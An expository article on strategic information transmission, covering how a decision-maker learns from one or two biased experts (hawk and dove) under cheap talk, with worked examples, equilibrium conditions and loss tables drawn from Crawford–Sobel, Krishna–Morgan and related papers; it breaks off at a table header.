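# Learning the truth from biased experts with opposed interests

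## The problem: advice from experts who want different decisions

People who make decisions often lack the facts they need to make the right one, and the people who have those facts often want a slightly different decision. An investment bank, for example, knows more than its client about whether a merger makes sense, but it earns a fee if the merger goes ahead. Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that studies how much a listener can learn from such an adviser. Its founding model, from 1982, has one adviser and one listener. Much of the later work adds advisers and studies whether a listener does better when they want to move her decision in opposite directions.

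Suppose a head of government must set a defence budget. Two advisers have read the same intelligence, and both know what level of spending the threat warrants. One is a hawk who wants her to spend somewhat more than that, and the other is a dove who wants her to spend somewhat less. She knows their leanings but not what the intelligence shows. The hawk names a high figure and the dove a low one, and she has to decide what to believe.

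She can't rely on splitting the difference between the two advisers' figures. The midpoint would be exactly right if each adviser named the budget he would like best and their leanings were equally strong. But an adviser who expects her to split the difference will name a figure beyond the budget he wants, to pull the midpoint his way. Krishna and Morgan (1999) describe the same temptation in *A Model of Expertise*, where hawks may take more extreme positions if they know that the leader is also consulting doves. So to interpret the two figures, she has to work out what each adviser expects her to do with them.

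### The standard example

Economists usually study the problem in a very bare form. The head of government becomes the decision-maker (many papers call her the receiver), and the advisers become experts (senders). The fact that they know and she does not is the state, written θ. It is a number between 0 and 1, and before anyone speaks every value is equally likely as far as she can tell. She then chooses a number y, the decision. Her payoff is

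−(y − θ)²

so her best decision is the one that matches the state, and a miss twice as large costs her four times as much. Expert i has the payoff

−(y − θ − bᵢ)²

where bᵢ is his bias: in state θ he would like the decision θ + bᵢ. The hawk has a positive bias and the dove a negative one, which makes their biases opposed. Two hawks, one keener than the other, have like biases. Everybody knows the biases.

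A biased expert in this model still cares about the facts. If the threat turns out to be greater by some amount, the hawk's preferred budget rises by that same amount, and so does the dove's. This shared response leaves room for communication. Wolitzky (2024) describes the two extremes in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. If the expert and the decision-maker want the same thing in every state, he can tell the truth and she can believe him. If every gain of hers is an equal loss of his, she can do no better than ignore him. Thomas Schelling had noticed this contrast by 1960, and the wish to understand the cases in between led to the 1982 model.

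The reports are cheap talk. Making one doesn't directly affect the expert's payoff, it binds nobody, and the decision-maker can't check it. An expert therefore cares about his report only because of the decision it leads to.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs from which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Most of this literature uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has three requirements. First, in every state the expert sends a report that leads to a decision he likes at least as well as any other he could bring about. Second, after every report the decision-maker takes the best decision given her beliefs, which with these payoffs is the average of the states she thinks possible. Third, her beliefs follow from the expert's reporting rule by Bayes' theorem wherever the theorem applies. It does not apply to a report that the rule never produces, so the definition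 leaves her beliefs after such a report largely open, which matters a great deal with two experts, though little with one.

Full revelation is an equilibrium in which the decision maker always learns the state exactly, so her loss is zero. Babbling is an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information and she ignores them. She then always chooses ½, and her expected loss (the average squared error) is 1/12, or about 0.083. With expert advice, her expected loss is never below zero or above 1/12.

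### What one expert can convey

Suppose the decision-maker hears only from the hawk, whose bias b is greater than zero, and takes his reports at face value. In state θ he would report θ + b and get exactly what he wants. She knows this, so she would subtract b from whatever he says. He would then add 2b, she would subtract 2b, and they would never reach a point where his report is exact and she still believes it.

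Wolitzky gives a version with only four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. If the decision-maker believes every report, an expert who sees state 0 and reports it truthfully gets the decision 0, which is 3/16 below his ideal. Claiming ¼ would get him a decision only 1/16 above it, so he lies. With a bias of 1/8 or less, he would tell the truth, because even the smallest lie would overshoot his ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short. But this holds only because the states are too far apart for him to exaggerate slightly. If they were close enough together, any fixed bias would lead him to lie.

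A biased expert can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that every equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model divides the range of states into intervals, and the expert in effect reports only which interval the state lies in.

Given any two decisions that his reports sometimes bring about, the expert prefers the one closer to θ + b. He is indifferent in the one state where θ + b is halfway between them. He prefers the lower decision in every state below that one and the higher decision in every state above it. Every state that leads to the lower decision therefore lies below every state that leads to the higher one. Since this holds for every pair of decisions, the states that lead to any given decision form an interval.

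It also limits the number of possible decisions. The lower decision is an average of states below the point of indifference, so it cannot lie above that point. The halfway mark between the two decisions lies b above that point, so the decisions must be at least 2b apart. Only a limited number can therefore fit between 0 and 1.

Where the boundaries fall follows from the same indifference. Call three neighbouring boundaries aₙ₋₁, aₙ and aₙ₊₁. The decision-maker picks the middle of whichever interval she hears. At the boundary aₙ the expert must be indifferent between the middle of the interval below and the middle of the interval above, so aₙ + b lies halfway between those two midpoints. Written out and rearranged, this is

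aₙ₊₁ − aₙ = (aₙ − aₙ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. An expert who wants higher decisions can be fairly precise about low states and only vague about high ones. When the hawk says that the threat is small he is speaking against his own leaning, and she can take him more nearly at his word.

With b = 1/12, each interval is 1/3 longer than the last. Two intervals that fill the range therefore have lengths 1/3 and 2/3, with the boundary at 1/3. The decision-maker chooses 1/6 when she hears "low" and 2/3 when she hears "high". At the boundary, the expert's ideal is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, which is 1/4 away from each decision, so the expert is indifferent between them. An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the expected loss, so the loss is (1/27 + 8/27)/12 = 1/36. A third interval does not fit, because three lengths that grow by 1/3 add up to the whole range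 only if the first is zero.

Krishna and Morgan work out the cases b = 1/40 and b = 1/9, which go into the table beside this one.

| Bias of the one expert | Boundaries | Decisions that follow | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 1/20, 1/5, 9/20, 4/5 | 0.0083 |
| 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/6, 2/3 | 0.0278 (1/36) |
| 1/9 | 5/18 | 5/36, 23/36 | 0.0332 |
| ¼ or more | none | ½ | 0.0833 (1/12) |

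The last row comes from the same rule. Two intervals whose lengths differ by 4b fit into a range of length 1 only if 4b is less than 1. When the bias b is ¼ or more, there is no boundary, and the expert says nothing useful.

An expert with a bias of ¼ still wants the decision to depend on the facts. He wants a decision of 0.25 when the state is 0 and 0.75 when it is ½, so his preferred decision moves one for one with the state. His expected loss is always the decision-maker's expected loss plus b², so anything that makes her better informed helps him by the same amount. Before he learns the state, he would gladly commit to telling the truth if he could. Once he knows the state, he would rather exaggerate, and because she knows this, both have larger expected losses than if he could commit.

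Sobel and Crawford proved their results for a much wider class of payoffs than the squared losses used here. Their theorem that these interval equilibria exist still holds, although their proof contained errors that Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. Sobel and Crawford also showed that, under some further conditions, the decision-maker does better as the expert's preferences come closer to hers, provided the two play the most informative equilibrium available.

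### The same game has many equilibria

Babbling is an equilibrium whatever the expert's bias, even if he shares the decision-maker's preferences entirely. If she ignores all reports, he loses nothing by talking at random, and if he talks at random, she is right to ignore him.

There are usually other equilibria between babbling and the finest division. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) restates the general result that if the largest possible number of intervals is N, there is an equilibrium with every number from 1 up to N. When the expert's bias is 1/40, there are four equilibria, and the decision-maker's expected losses are about 0.083, 0.021, 0.011 and 0.008. The same two people, with the same preferences and the same facts, could be in any of the four, though her expected loss is about ten times as large in the worst as in the best.

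Most papers assume the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel justified this by noting that both sides prefer it before the expert learns the state. This is sensible, but an expert who already knows the state may prefer a different one. With a bias of 1/12 and a state of 5/12, babbling leads to a decision of ½, which is the expert's ideal, while the informative equilibrium leads to 2/3.

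Later work has looked for firmer grounds. One proposal, which Wolitzky credits to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, rules out any equilibrium in which an expert who sees the lowest possible state would gain if he could prove it. The idea is that a hawk who says "there is no threat at all" ought to be believable. With b = 1/12, babbling gives that hawk ½ when he wants 1/12, so he would rather she knew the truth and chose 0, which rules out babbling. The two-interval equilibrium gives him 1/6, which is exactly as far from his ideal as 0 is, so he would gain nothing from proof and the equilibrium is allowed.

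Gordon and colleagues instead assume that messages have an agreed order, so that the expert never sends a lower message in a higher state and the decision-maker never answers a higher message with a lower decision. They then repeatedly eliminate every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Under a regularity condition that the standard example meets, only the most informative equilibrium remains, and two players who keep adjusting to each other's last strategy also reach it. In that equilibrium, an expert with an upward bias uses only the highest messages. He always exaggerates, but the decision-maker accounts for this, so he still conveys as much information as any equilibrium allows.

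That argument depends heavily on the agreed order, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a player's best reply can break the order even when the other player keeps to it. Both selection arguments also concern a single expert. With two experts, Krishna and Morgan mostly simply focus on the most informative equilibrium. So a theorem proving that there is an equilibrium in which opposed experts tell the truth shows that truthful reporting would be stable if everyone already expected it, but does not predict that people would come to expect it.

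### Bringing in the second expert

The dove has a bias of −1/12. If he were the only expert, he would mirror the hawk and report whether the state is above or below 2/3. If neither expert knew about the other, the decision-maker could combine the two reports and learn which third of the range the state lies in. Her expected loss would fall from 1/36 to 1/108.

That arrangement fails once the experts find out. Suppose the state is 0.3. The dove will say "below 2/3". If the hawk honestly says "below 1/3", the decision maker chooses 1/6. If he says "above 1/3", she chooses ½. He wants about 0.38, so he lies, as he would in every state between ¼ and 1/3. The dove does the same at the other end. Krishna and Morgan make this point with two experts biased in the same direction. Pooling their reports also looks like an improvement until each expert takes account of the other. Adding a second expert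 changes what the first one reports, so we need a new analysis to tell whether the decision maker ends up better or worse informed.

The result of that analysis depends on four features of the situation. One is who knows what. The hawk and the dove have read the same intelligence, so if either lies, their reports may disagree, and she may be able to use that disagreement (cross-checking). If each had read a different half of the file, honest reports could differ as much as dishonest ones, so she could not check one against the other.

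The direction of the biases also matters. Two hawks both gain if the decision is slightly above the truth, so neither has a reason to expose the other. With a hawk and a dove, any small move away from the truth hurts one of them. This opposition between the experts is different from opposition to the decision-maker. Here the hawk and the dove are each only 1/12 away from her, and 1/6 away from each other.

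It also matters whether anyone can check the reports. In cheap talk, an expert can say anything, whatever the truth is. If he has documents that he can withhold but not forge, what he can show depends on the truth, and much of the reasoning above no longer applies.

The last feature is commitment, the decision-maker's ability to bind herself in advance to a rule for using what she hears. Wolitzky notes that commitment makes more outcomes possible, because her decision no longer has to be the one she would choose after hearing the report. Suppose she consults only the hawk, whose bias is 1/12, and can promise to do whatever he recommends. He would recommend θ + 1/12 in every state. Her decision would always be 1/12 too high, and she would lose 1/144, a quarter of what she loses when he reports in intervals. But she could work out the exact state from his recommendation, and would then want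 to subtract the 1/12. Unless something holds her to the promise, she will do so, and an expert who expects this will go back to saying "low" or "high".

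## Two equally informed experts who report at the same time

A decision-maker who listens to one expert can't tell whether he has lied, but she can cross-check the reports of two experts who have read the same intelligence. Suppose the hawk and the dove each write down the state without seeing what the other writes, and she expects both to write the truth. If the two numbers match, she chooses that number. If they differ, she knows that at least one expert has lied.

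An expert will lie, even knowing that the reports won't match, if he prefers the decision she makes after a mismatch to the correct one. That decision is called the disagreement action, and it can depend on both reports. She would like it to hurt the liar, but the reports don't show her which expert lied. The action must therefore leave either expert, if he was the one who lied, no better off than if he had told the truth.

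It is enough to consider experts who name the state outright, even though they could also talk in some code. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that whenever the decision-maker can learn every state in some equilibrium, there is another equilibrium with the same decisions in which both experts simply name the state.

### A hawk and a dove

In state s, a hawk with bias b has an ideal decision of s + b and therefore prefers every decision strictly between s and s + 2b to the correct decision, s. A dove with bias −c likewise prefers every decision strictly between s − 2c and s.

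Let both biases have size 1/12, as before, and suppose that the hawk reports 0.55 and the dove 0.45. If the state is 0.45, the hawk has exaggerated, and he prefers any decision between 0.45 and about 0.62 to 0.45 itself. If the state is 0.55, the dove has understated it, and he prefers any decision between about 0.38 and 0.55 to 0.55 itself. (Both might have lied, but an equilibrium only requires that neither expert gains by deviating alone.) If the decision maker chooses the midpoint, 0.5, the expert who lied gains in either case.

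A decision of 0.3 benefits neither expert. The hawk wanted to raise the decision but has lowered it. The dove wanted a lower decision, but his ideal was about 0.47, and he is now twice as far from it as he would have been if the decision had matched the truth.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let the hawk report h and the dove report d. If h is below d, each expert has reported against his own leaning, and any decision between the two numbers will do. The difficult case is the natural one, where h is above d. She then has to avoid two ranges:

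- from d to d + 2b, which would reward a lying hawk
- from h − 2c to h, which would reward a lying dove

Consider the two ends of the scale. A decision of 0 can never reward the hawk, and it rewards the dove only if h is less than 2c. A decision of 1 can never reward the dove, and it rewards the hawk only if d is greater than 1 − 2b. For both ends to fail, d must be above 1 − 2b while h is below 2c. Since d is below h, this can happen only if 1 − 2b is less than 2c, which means that b + c is more than ½. And if b + c is more than ½, there are always two such reports, and the two ranges then overlap and leave her no safe decision anywhere on the scale. With opposed biases, full revelation is therefore possible exactly when

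|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ ½

where b₁ and b₂ are the two experts' biases. The derivation also supplies a rule that works whenever the condition holds. After a mismatch with h above d, she chooses 0 if h is at least 2c, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the biases are instead +0.3 and −0.3, so their sizes add up to 0.6, and the reports are again 0.55 and 0.45. If the state is 0.45, the hawk's ideal decision is 0.75, and he prefers every decision above 0.45 to the truth. If the state is 0.55, the dove's ideal is 0.25, and he prefers every decision below 0.55 to the truth. Every possible decision falls in at least one of these ranges, so whatever she plans to do when she sees these two reports, the hawk will lie in state 0.45 or the dove will lie in state 0.55.

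No equilibrium brings the decision to within less than 0.05 of the truth in both states. Suppose one did. In state 0.45 the hawk would be more than 0.25 from his ideal, so he would gain from any decision between 0.5 and 1. In state 0.55 the dove would gain from any decision between 0 and 0.5. She would hear the same pair of reports if the hawk, in state 0.45, said what he says in state 0.55, or if the dove, in state 0.55, said what he says in state 0.45. Whatever she decided after hearing that pair, at least one of them would gain by deviating, so this can't be an equilibrium. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, proved a general version: where full revelation is impossible, there are two regions of states and a fixed margin such that every equilibrium misses by more than that margin throughout at least one of the regions.

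These arguments assume that the experts do not randomise. If they do, a lie can lead to an unpredictable decision, which experts with squared losses dislike. Ambrus and Takahashi show that this extra deterrent, or extra rounds of talk, can sometimes make full revelation possible. But the deterrent weakens as the biases grow. For equal and opposed biases on the scale from 0 to 1, their bound rules out full revelation once each bias exceeds about 0.56, even if the experts randomise.

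The decision maker can also lose little when full revelation fails. If a hawk has a bias of 0.5 and a dove has a bias of only −0.01, the sizes of their biases add up to more than ½, so she can't always learn the exact state. Yet if she ignored the hawk and listened only to the dove, he could tell her which of seven intervals the state lies in, and her expected loss would be about 0.003.

### The general condition

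Battaglini worked out when full revelation is possible for states on a line segment, and Ambrus and Takahashi extended the condition to any set of states. For any two states A and B, there must be a decision that the decision maker could justify by some belief, and that neither the first expert in A nor the second expert in B would prefer to the decision she would make if she knew the state. If every pair of states has such a decision, she can use it as her disagreement action, so neither expert gains by lying and full revelation is an equilibrium. If any pair lacks one, full revelation is impossible.

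Whether full revelation is possible depends only on the range of possible states and the two biases, not on how likely the decision maker thought each state was beforehand. Larger biases widen the ranges of tempting decisions, so if full revelation is impossible for one pair of biases, it stays impossible when either expert becomes more biased in the same direction. A wider range of states makes full revelation easier. It is always possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states, which is again ½ on the scale from 0 to 1.

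If the state could be any number, full revelation would always be possible. An expert can prefer a decision to the truth only if it lies within twice his bias of the state, so a decision far enough away is worse than the truth for both experts. With biases of ±0.3 and reports of 0.55 and 0.45, the decision maker could choose −10. On the bounded scale, no decision would be bad for both experts in this example.

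### Two hawks

When both experts are hawks, who want a higher decision than the decision-maker does, she can learn the truth by believing whichever report is lower. If one hawk tells the truth and the other exaggerates, she ignores the exaggeration. If the other understates instead, he lowers the decision, which he doesn't want. Neither gains by lying, however large their biases, so both tell the truth. With two doves, who want a lower decision than she does, she believes the higher report.

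The limit of ½ does not apply here, because when she follows the lower report, neither hawk can get a decision he would lie for. A hawk with a bias of 0.3 tells her nothing when she consults him alone. Two such hawks can tell her everything, but a hawk and a dove with biases of the same size can't. In this model, then, opposition between the experts is an obstacle. She can give the experts a reason to tell the truth because both know the state, and this is easier when one end of the scale is bad for both of them.

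### The origin of the question in Congress

The problem came into political science through the study of US congressional committees, which know more about a bill than the chamber that votes on it. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modeled it in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee* (1989). Two committee members, with biases b and −b, know the state. The chamber, treated as its median voter, does not. The game described above corresponds to their "open rule", under which the chamber hears both members and then passes whatever it likes.

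Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, trace the results of this model to its disagreement action. Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that the chamber learns nothing from conflicting reports and so falls back on ½, the best decision for someone with no information. If the state is far from ½, this is enough to keep both members honest, because a decision of ½ would overshoot what either of them wants. But if the state lies above ½ by less than 2b, the dove would rather have ½ than the truth, so he contradicts the hawk to get it. The hawk does the same on the other side. Within 2b of ½, therefore, the members reveal nothing and the chamber chooses ½. Its expected loss is

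16b³/3

for any b up to ¼. With b = 1/12, the chamber learns the exact state below 1/3 and above 2/3 and nothing in between, and it loses 1/324. That is a ninth of what it would lose by listening to one member alone.

In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let the action taken after a disagreement depend on what the two members had said, and chose it to punish lies as well as possible. Full revelation then becomes an equilibrium for every b up to ¼. This is the same ½ limit as before, since the two biases are equal in size and add up to ½ when b is ¼.

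This changed the theory's advice about procedure. Gilligan and Krehbiel had compared the open rule with a "closed rule", under which the chamber may only accept one member's bill or keep the status quo, while the other member gives a speech. They found that this form of commitment could leave the chamber better off. The table gives the chamber's expected loss, using figures from Battaglini and colleagues.

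| Size of each member's bias | Equilibrium | Loss, open rule | Loss, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0053 | 0.0073 |
| 0.1 | Krishna and Morgan | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0427 | 0.0187 |
| 0.2 | Krishna and Morgan | 0 | 0.0107 |

With a bias of 0.2, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria favour restricting the chamber's choice, while Krishna and Morgan's favour the open rule, which leaves the chamber free to choose. Both analyses assume the same members, biases and information, and under the open rule they differ only in what the chamber would do if the experts disagreed.

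### Are the beliefs after a mismatch plausible?

The decision-maker has not committed to the disagreement action, so it must be her best decision under some belief she could hold. In the first example, where the biases are 1/12 and the reports are 0.55 and 0.45, she can choose 0.3 only if she thinks the state is 0.3 on average. If only one expert has lied, the state is either 0.45 or 0.55, and her best decision lies between them. To choose 0.3, she must think it likely that both have lied and that even the dove has exaggerated the threat.

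Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this, because a mismatch never happens when both experts tell the truth. Battaglini warned that such equilibria may rest on beliefs that nobody would hold.

The problem is worst when the reports differ only slightly. If they are at least 2(b + c) apart, she can choose a decision between them that rewards neither expert, and justify it by supposing that one expert told the truth but she doesn't know which. With biases of 1/12 and reports of 0.2 and 0.8, she can choose 0.5, which is too far from either report to benefit an expert who lied. With reports of 0.50 and 0.51, she has to choose a decision below about 0.34 or above about 0.67, although both experts have told her that the state is about ½.

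Ambrus and Takahashi formalize this as a test they call diagonal continuity. As the two experts' observations approach the same state, the decision must approach the one she would take if both had observed exactly that state. One reason to require this is that experts can misread things. If the hawk and the dove read the same file and come away with slightly different numbers, the budget should not change wildly. Ambrus and Takahashi also show that the property follows if her beliefs are the limit of what she would believe as the experts' errors shrink to zero, though only under conditions on the reporting rules that they call fairly strong.

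With a hawk and a dove, no fully revealing equilibrium passes the test, however small their biases. If the hawk reports a number just above s and the dove reports s, the two ranges the decision maker must avoid join and surround s, so the decision has to jump down by about 2c or up by about 2b. Making the range of states unbounded doesn't help, because the jump happens right next to the truth. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium also fails, because the slightest disagreement about a state of 0.9 moves the decision to ½.

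Two hawks pass the test because, when their reports are close together, the lower report is close to both, and the decision-maker only has to believe that the hawk who reported the higher number was exaggerating.

These objections weaken the results showing that full revelation is possible, but not those showing that it is impossible. If no fully revealing equilibrium exists even when implausible beliefs are allowed, none exists when beliefs must be plausible. Ambrus and Takahashi, in an earlier draft, called their impossibility results the more valuable ones for this reason. So we can be confident that a hawk and a dove who don't randomise cannot reveal everything above the ½ limit, but much less confident that they will below it.

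The test is also strict, since even the interval equilibrium with one expert fails it at the boundaries. A hawk with a bias of 1/12 who misreads a state just below 1/3 as one just above it moves the decision from 1/6 to 2/3. With one expert, though, an error that small matters only if the state is next to a boundary. In the fully revealing equilibrium with a hawk and a dove, it matters in any state whenever the hawk's reading is higher than the dove's.

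### A third expert, and the danger of collusion

With three experts who all know the state, these difficulties largely disappear. The decision-maker can choose the middle of the three reports. If two experts tell the truth, the middle report is true whatever the third one writes, so a single expert can't change the decision by lying. This works for any biases and on any scale. It doesn't require strange beliefs, since she only has to suppose that the odd one out is wrong, and small misreadings change the decision only slightly. With more than three experts, she can follow the number that all but one of them agree on.

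The incentive to be honest is weak, though. If the other two tell the truth, an expert's report makes no difference, so he loses nothing by lying.

Truthful reporting also depends on the experts acting separately, since experts in an equilibrium may still gain by deviating together. Suppose that the state is 0.5 and the panel has a dove and two hawks, whose biases are 0.1 and 0.2. If the hawks agree to report 0.6, the middle report is 0.6 whatever the dove says, and both hawks prefer that to 0.5. The decision maker then discards the dove's truthful report as the odd one out.

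Two hawks on their own can do the same thing. Believing the lower report stops either of them from exaggerating alone, but if both report 0.6, the lower report is 0.6. They only need an understanding that each will exaggerate a little.

No joint lie makes both a hawk and a dove better off unless one of them can compensate the other. Compared with a decision that matches the truth, any higher decision is worse for the dove and any lower one is worse for the hawk.

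## Experts who speak in turn, and what happens when both are extreme

Advisers usually meet together, so whoever speaks second has heard the first. Speaking openly may guard against collusion. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that if advisers can discuss their strategies beforehand, no way of consulting them privately is both efficient and safe from collusion, and contrasts this with procedures in which they speak publicly and in turn.

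Krishna and Morgan study the simplest such procedure in *A Model of Expertise*. Both experts know the state. The first makes a public report, the second hears it and makes his own, and the decision-maker then chooses. Everything else is as in the standard example.

### A lie that the second expert will repeat

When two hawks report at the same time, the decision-maker can learn the truth by following the lower number. This rule can fail when the hawks speak in turn. Suppose their biases are 0.1 and 0.2, the state is 0.5, and the first hawk says 0.55. If the second says 0.5, the decision is 0.5. If he repeats 0.55, the decision is 0.55, which is closer to the 0.7 he wants, so he repeats it. The first hawk foresees this and gains by lying, because 0.55 is also closer to the 0.6 he wants.

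With simultaneous reports, the first hawk had to take the second's honest report as given. When they speak in turn, the second hawk can respond to the first's lie. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, his response must be the best one for him after any report he might hear, so he can't credibly promise to tell the truth whatever the first hawk says.

Krishna and Morgan prove that no other rule for reading the reports gives full revelation. Suppose the decision maker always learned the state from two hawks, and compare the states 0.50 and 0.51. In state 0.50, the first hawk could say what he says in state 0.51. The second hawk could then get a decision of 0.51 by replying as he would in that state. He can't get a slightly higher decision, because he would have done so when the state really was 0.51. So he settles for 0.51, which both hawks prefer to 0.50, and the decision maker doesn't learn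 the true state.

With a hawk and a dove, the decision maker can't always learn the state, but the problem arises only near one end of the scale. If the dove speaks first and the hawk's bias is 1/12, then in any state above 5/6 the hawk prefers every higher decision on the scale to the correct one. For the decision maker to always learn the state, the hawk must have no way of raising the decision after the dove says 0.95, because he would use it when the state was 0.95. But then the dove can also say 0.95 when the state is 0.96 and get a lower decision, because the hawk can't raise it. If the hawk speaks first, the same problem arises near zero.

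### Why a second hawk adds nothing

A second expert could still be useful without bringing about full revelation. Krishna and Morgan show that a second expert is no use if they are biased in the same direction as the first, and at least as strongly.

In one example, two hawks have biases of 1/40 and 1/9. If the decision-maker hears only the less biased hawk, she learns which of four intervals the state lies in, and her loss is 0.0083. If she could hear both while each believed he was her only adviser, her loss would fall to 0.0081. But when the hawks know about each other, the best equilibrium in which both reports matter has boundaries at 1/72, 23/180 and 41/120. Her loss is then 0.0247, about three times her loss with the less biased hawk alone.

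The second hawk can keep the first from lowering the decision, but this is the wrong kind of discipline, because the decision-maker's problem is that both hawks want to raise it. In another equilibrium of the same example, the lowest boundary is at 1/180. Just above it, the first hawk would prefer the lowest decision, 1/360, to the 23/360 he is supposed to bring about. But if he recommended 1/360, the second hawk would object and get 83/360, so the first hawk doesn't recommend it.

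At any boundary between two intervals, the less biased hawk must not prefer the higher of the two neighbouring decisions. If he did, the other hawk would prefer it too, so in states just below the boundary the first speaker would exaggerate and the second would back him up. Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by at least 4b, where b is the smaller bias. The decision-maker wants the intervals to be as equal as possible, and the less biased hawk alone gives her intervals that grow by exactly 4b.

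Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, because bad advice drives out good. Before anyone learns the state, even the more biased hawk would agree to be left out, because he too gains when she is better informed.

Their proof covers only equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower decision, and others exist. With biases of 11/160 and 3/20, for example, the decision in one equilibrium falls from 0.19 to 0.1475 as the state passes 0.28, because the second hawk would turn any recommendation of 0.19 into 0.67. The decision-maker loses about 0.027 in this equilibrium, more than the 0.022 she would lose if she heard only the less biased hawk. But this one example doesn't show that every equilibrium of this kind is bad for her.

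### A hawk and a dove

Opposed experts help the decision maker when they speak in turn. If their biases are 1/12 and −1/12, her expected loss from hearing either one alone is 0.028. Alone, one expert would divide the range at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Those two boundaries can't both hold when both experts speak, but boundaries farther from the middle can.

Suppose the hawk says whether the state is below 2/9 and the dove says whether it is above 7/9. The decisions are then 1/9, ½ and 8/9. In state 2/9 the hawk's ideal is 11/36, which is 7/36 away from both 1/9 and ½, so he is indifferent between them. By symmetry, the dove is indifferent between ½ and 8/9 in state 7/9. The hawk now admits to a low state less often than he would alone, because exaggerating moves the decision only to ½ instead of 2/3. Even so, the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.016. This is an equilibrium whichever expert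 speaks first.

The decision maker can do far better if she uses the second expert's report to keep the first expert honest. To do this, she needs a rule for choosing between conflicting reports.

### The self-serving test

The decision-maker can ask whether the second expert would gain from his own advice if the first expert had told the truth. If he would, his advice is self-serving, and she follows the first expert. Otherwise she follows the second.

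In this example the dove speaks first and the hawk second, their biases are again 1/12, and the state is 0.5. Suppose the dove truthfully says 0.5. If the dove is right, the hawk would gain from any decision between 0.5 and about 0.67, so the decision maker ignores him if he names a number in that range. He can still get a decision of 0.67 or more, or one below 0.5, but he likes none of these better than 0.5, so he agrees with the dove.

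If the dove says 0.48 instead, the hawk can answer 0.65. This passes the test because 0.65 is too high for the hawk to want if the state were 0.48. But the state is 0.5, so the hawk's ideal is about 0.58 and he prefers 0.65 to 0.48. The dove's attempt to lower the decision slightly therefore raises it from 0.5 to 0.65. A larger lie also fails, because if the dove says 0.3, the hawk can name his own ideal and get it.

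The dove has no reason to exaggerate either, so he tells the truth. If he said 0.52, the hawk would accept it, and the decision would be higher when the dove wanted it lower.

The test works as long as the hawk has room to punish an understatement. When the dove names a number m, the hawk needs to be able to answer with m + 2b, where b is the hawk's bias, and this must not exceed 1. The decision-maker therefore learns every state below

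1 − 2b

exactly, for any b between 0 and ½. In states above that, the dove says only that the state is high, and she chooses the middle of the remaining range, 1 − b. With a bias of 1/12, she learns every state below 5/6, and her expected loss is 1/2592, or about 0.0004. That is an eighth of her loss in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium for committee members with the same biases.

The dove's bias doesn't appear in the formula, and even a very biased dove can speak first. A dove with very little bias causes a problem, though. Suppose his bias is −0.01, the hawk's is ¼ and the state is 1. If the dove admits that the state is high, the decision is ¾. If he says ½ instead, the hawk will answer 1, which suits the dove much better. The 1999 draft overlooks this case, but the fix is simple. If the dove's bias is less than half the hawk's, he can divide the high states into intervals, as he would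 if he were the only expert, and the decision maker still learns every state below 1 − 2b.

What she learns is limited because the scale has a top. Miura (2014) notes that if the state can be any number, reading the reports this way fully reveals it, though this result generally fails when the question has two dimensions.

The self-serving test requires less strange beliefs than the simultaneous game did. After a disagreement, the decision-maker only has to believe that one of the two experts told the truth, but she has to be rather naive about which one. If the dove says 0.48 when the state is 0.5, the hawk will answer 0.65. If the decision-maker thought about why the hawk chose that number, she might conclude that the state was just above 0.48, and the dove's punishment would disappear. The equilibrium is also fragile because if the dove misreads 0.50 as 0.49, a hawk who is sure of the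 true figure can push the decision to about 0.66.

### Extremists and the crossfire effect

If the hawk's bias is ½ or more, 1 − 2b is zero or less, and she learns nothing from the test. Krishna and Morgan call such an expert an extremist. Whatever the state, he likes the highest decision on the scale (or the lowest, if he is a dove) at least as much as the correct one. An expert with a smaller bias is a moderate. Even a moderate says nothing informative when she consults only him if his bias is ¼ or more. For example, a hawk with a bias of 1/3 would tell her nothing by himself, but if he speaks after a dove, she can learn every state below 1/3.

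When both experts are extremists with opposed biases, the decision maker learns nothing. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect. They mention the American television programme *Crossfire*, which set a right-wing extremist against a left-wing one, and describe the debate as "singularly uninformative".

To see why, suppose the dove speaks first and the decision maker learns something. She can't learn a whole run of states exactly, because of the argument about 0.95 and 0.96 above. That argument applied only near the top of the scale when the hawk's bias was 1/12, but with an extremist it applies everywhere. So the scale must split into intervals, with a boundary somewhere between a lower decision and a higher one.

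In a state just below that boundary, the hawk would prefer any higher decision on the scale to the lower one. Since he doesn't get one, he must have no way to raise the decision after the dove's report. The dove can make the same report in a state just above the boundary, and the hawk still can't raise the decision. The dove will do this if he prefers the lower decision there. If he prefers the higher one, he will exaggerate in states just below the boundary, and the hawk will go along. So the dove must be exactly indifferent at the boundary. As with one expert, this means the intervals on either side of it must differ in length by four times his bias. With a bias of ½, they would differ by 2, but the whole scale has length 1. There can therefore be no boundary, and she can only choose ½.

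This argument needs the hawk to be an extremist, but the dove's bias need only be ¼ or more. An extremist who speaks last therefore doesn't help even when the other expert is a moderate, because the decision maker learns only what the moderate would have told her by himself. If the extremist speaks first, the moderate can deter him from lying.

Krishna and Morgan illustrate this with biases of 1/2 and 1/3. The table includes their example and gives her loss in the equilibria described above.

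| First speaker's bias | Second speaker's bias | States she learns exactly | Expected loss |
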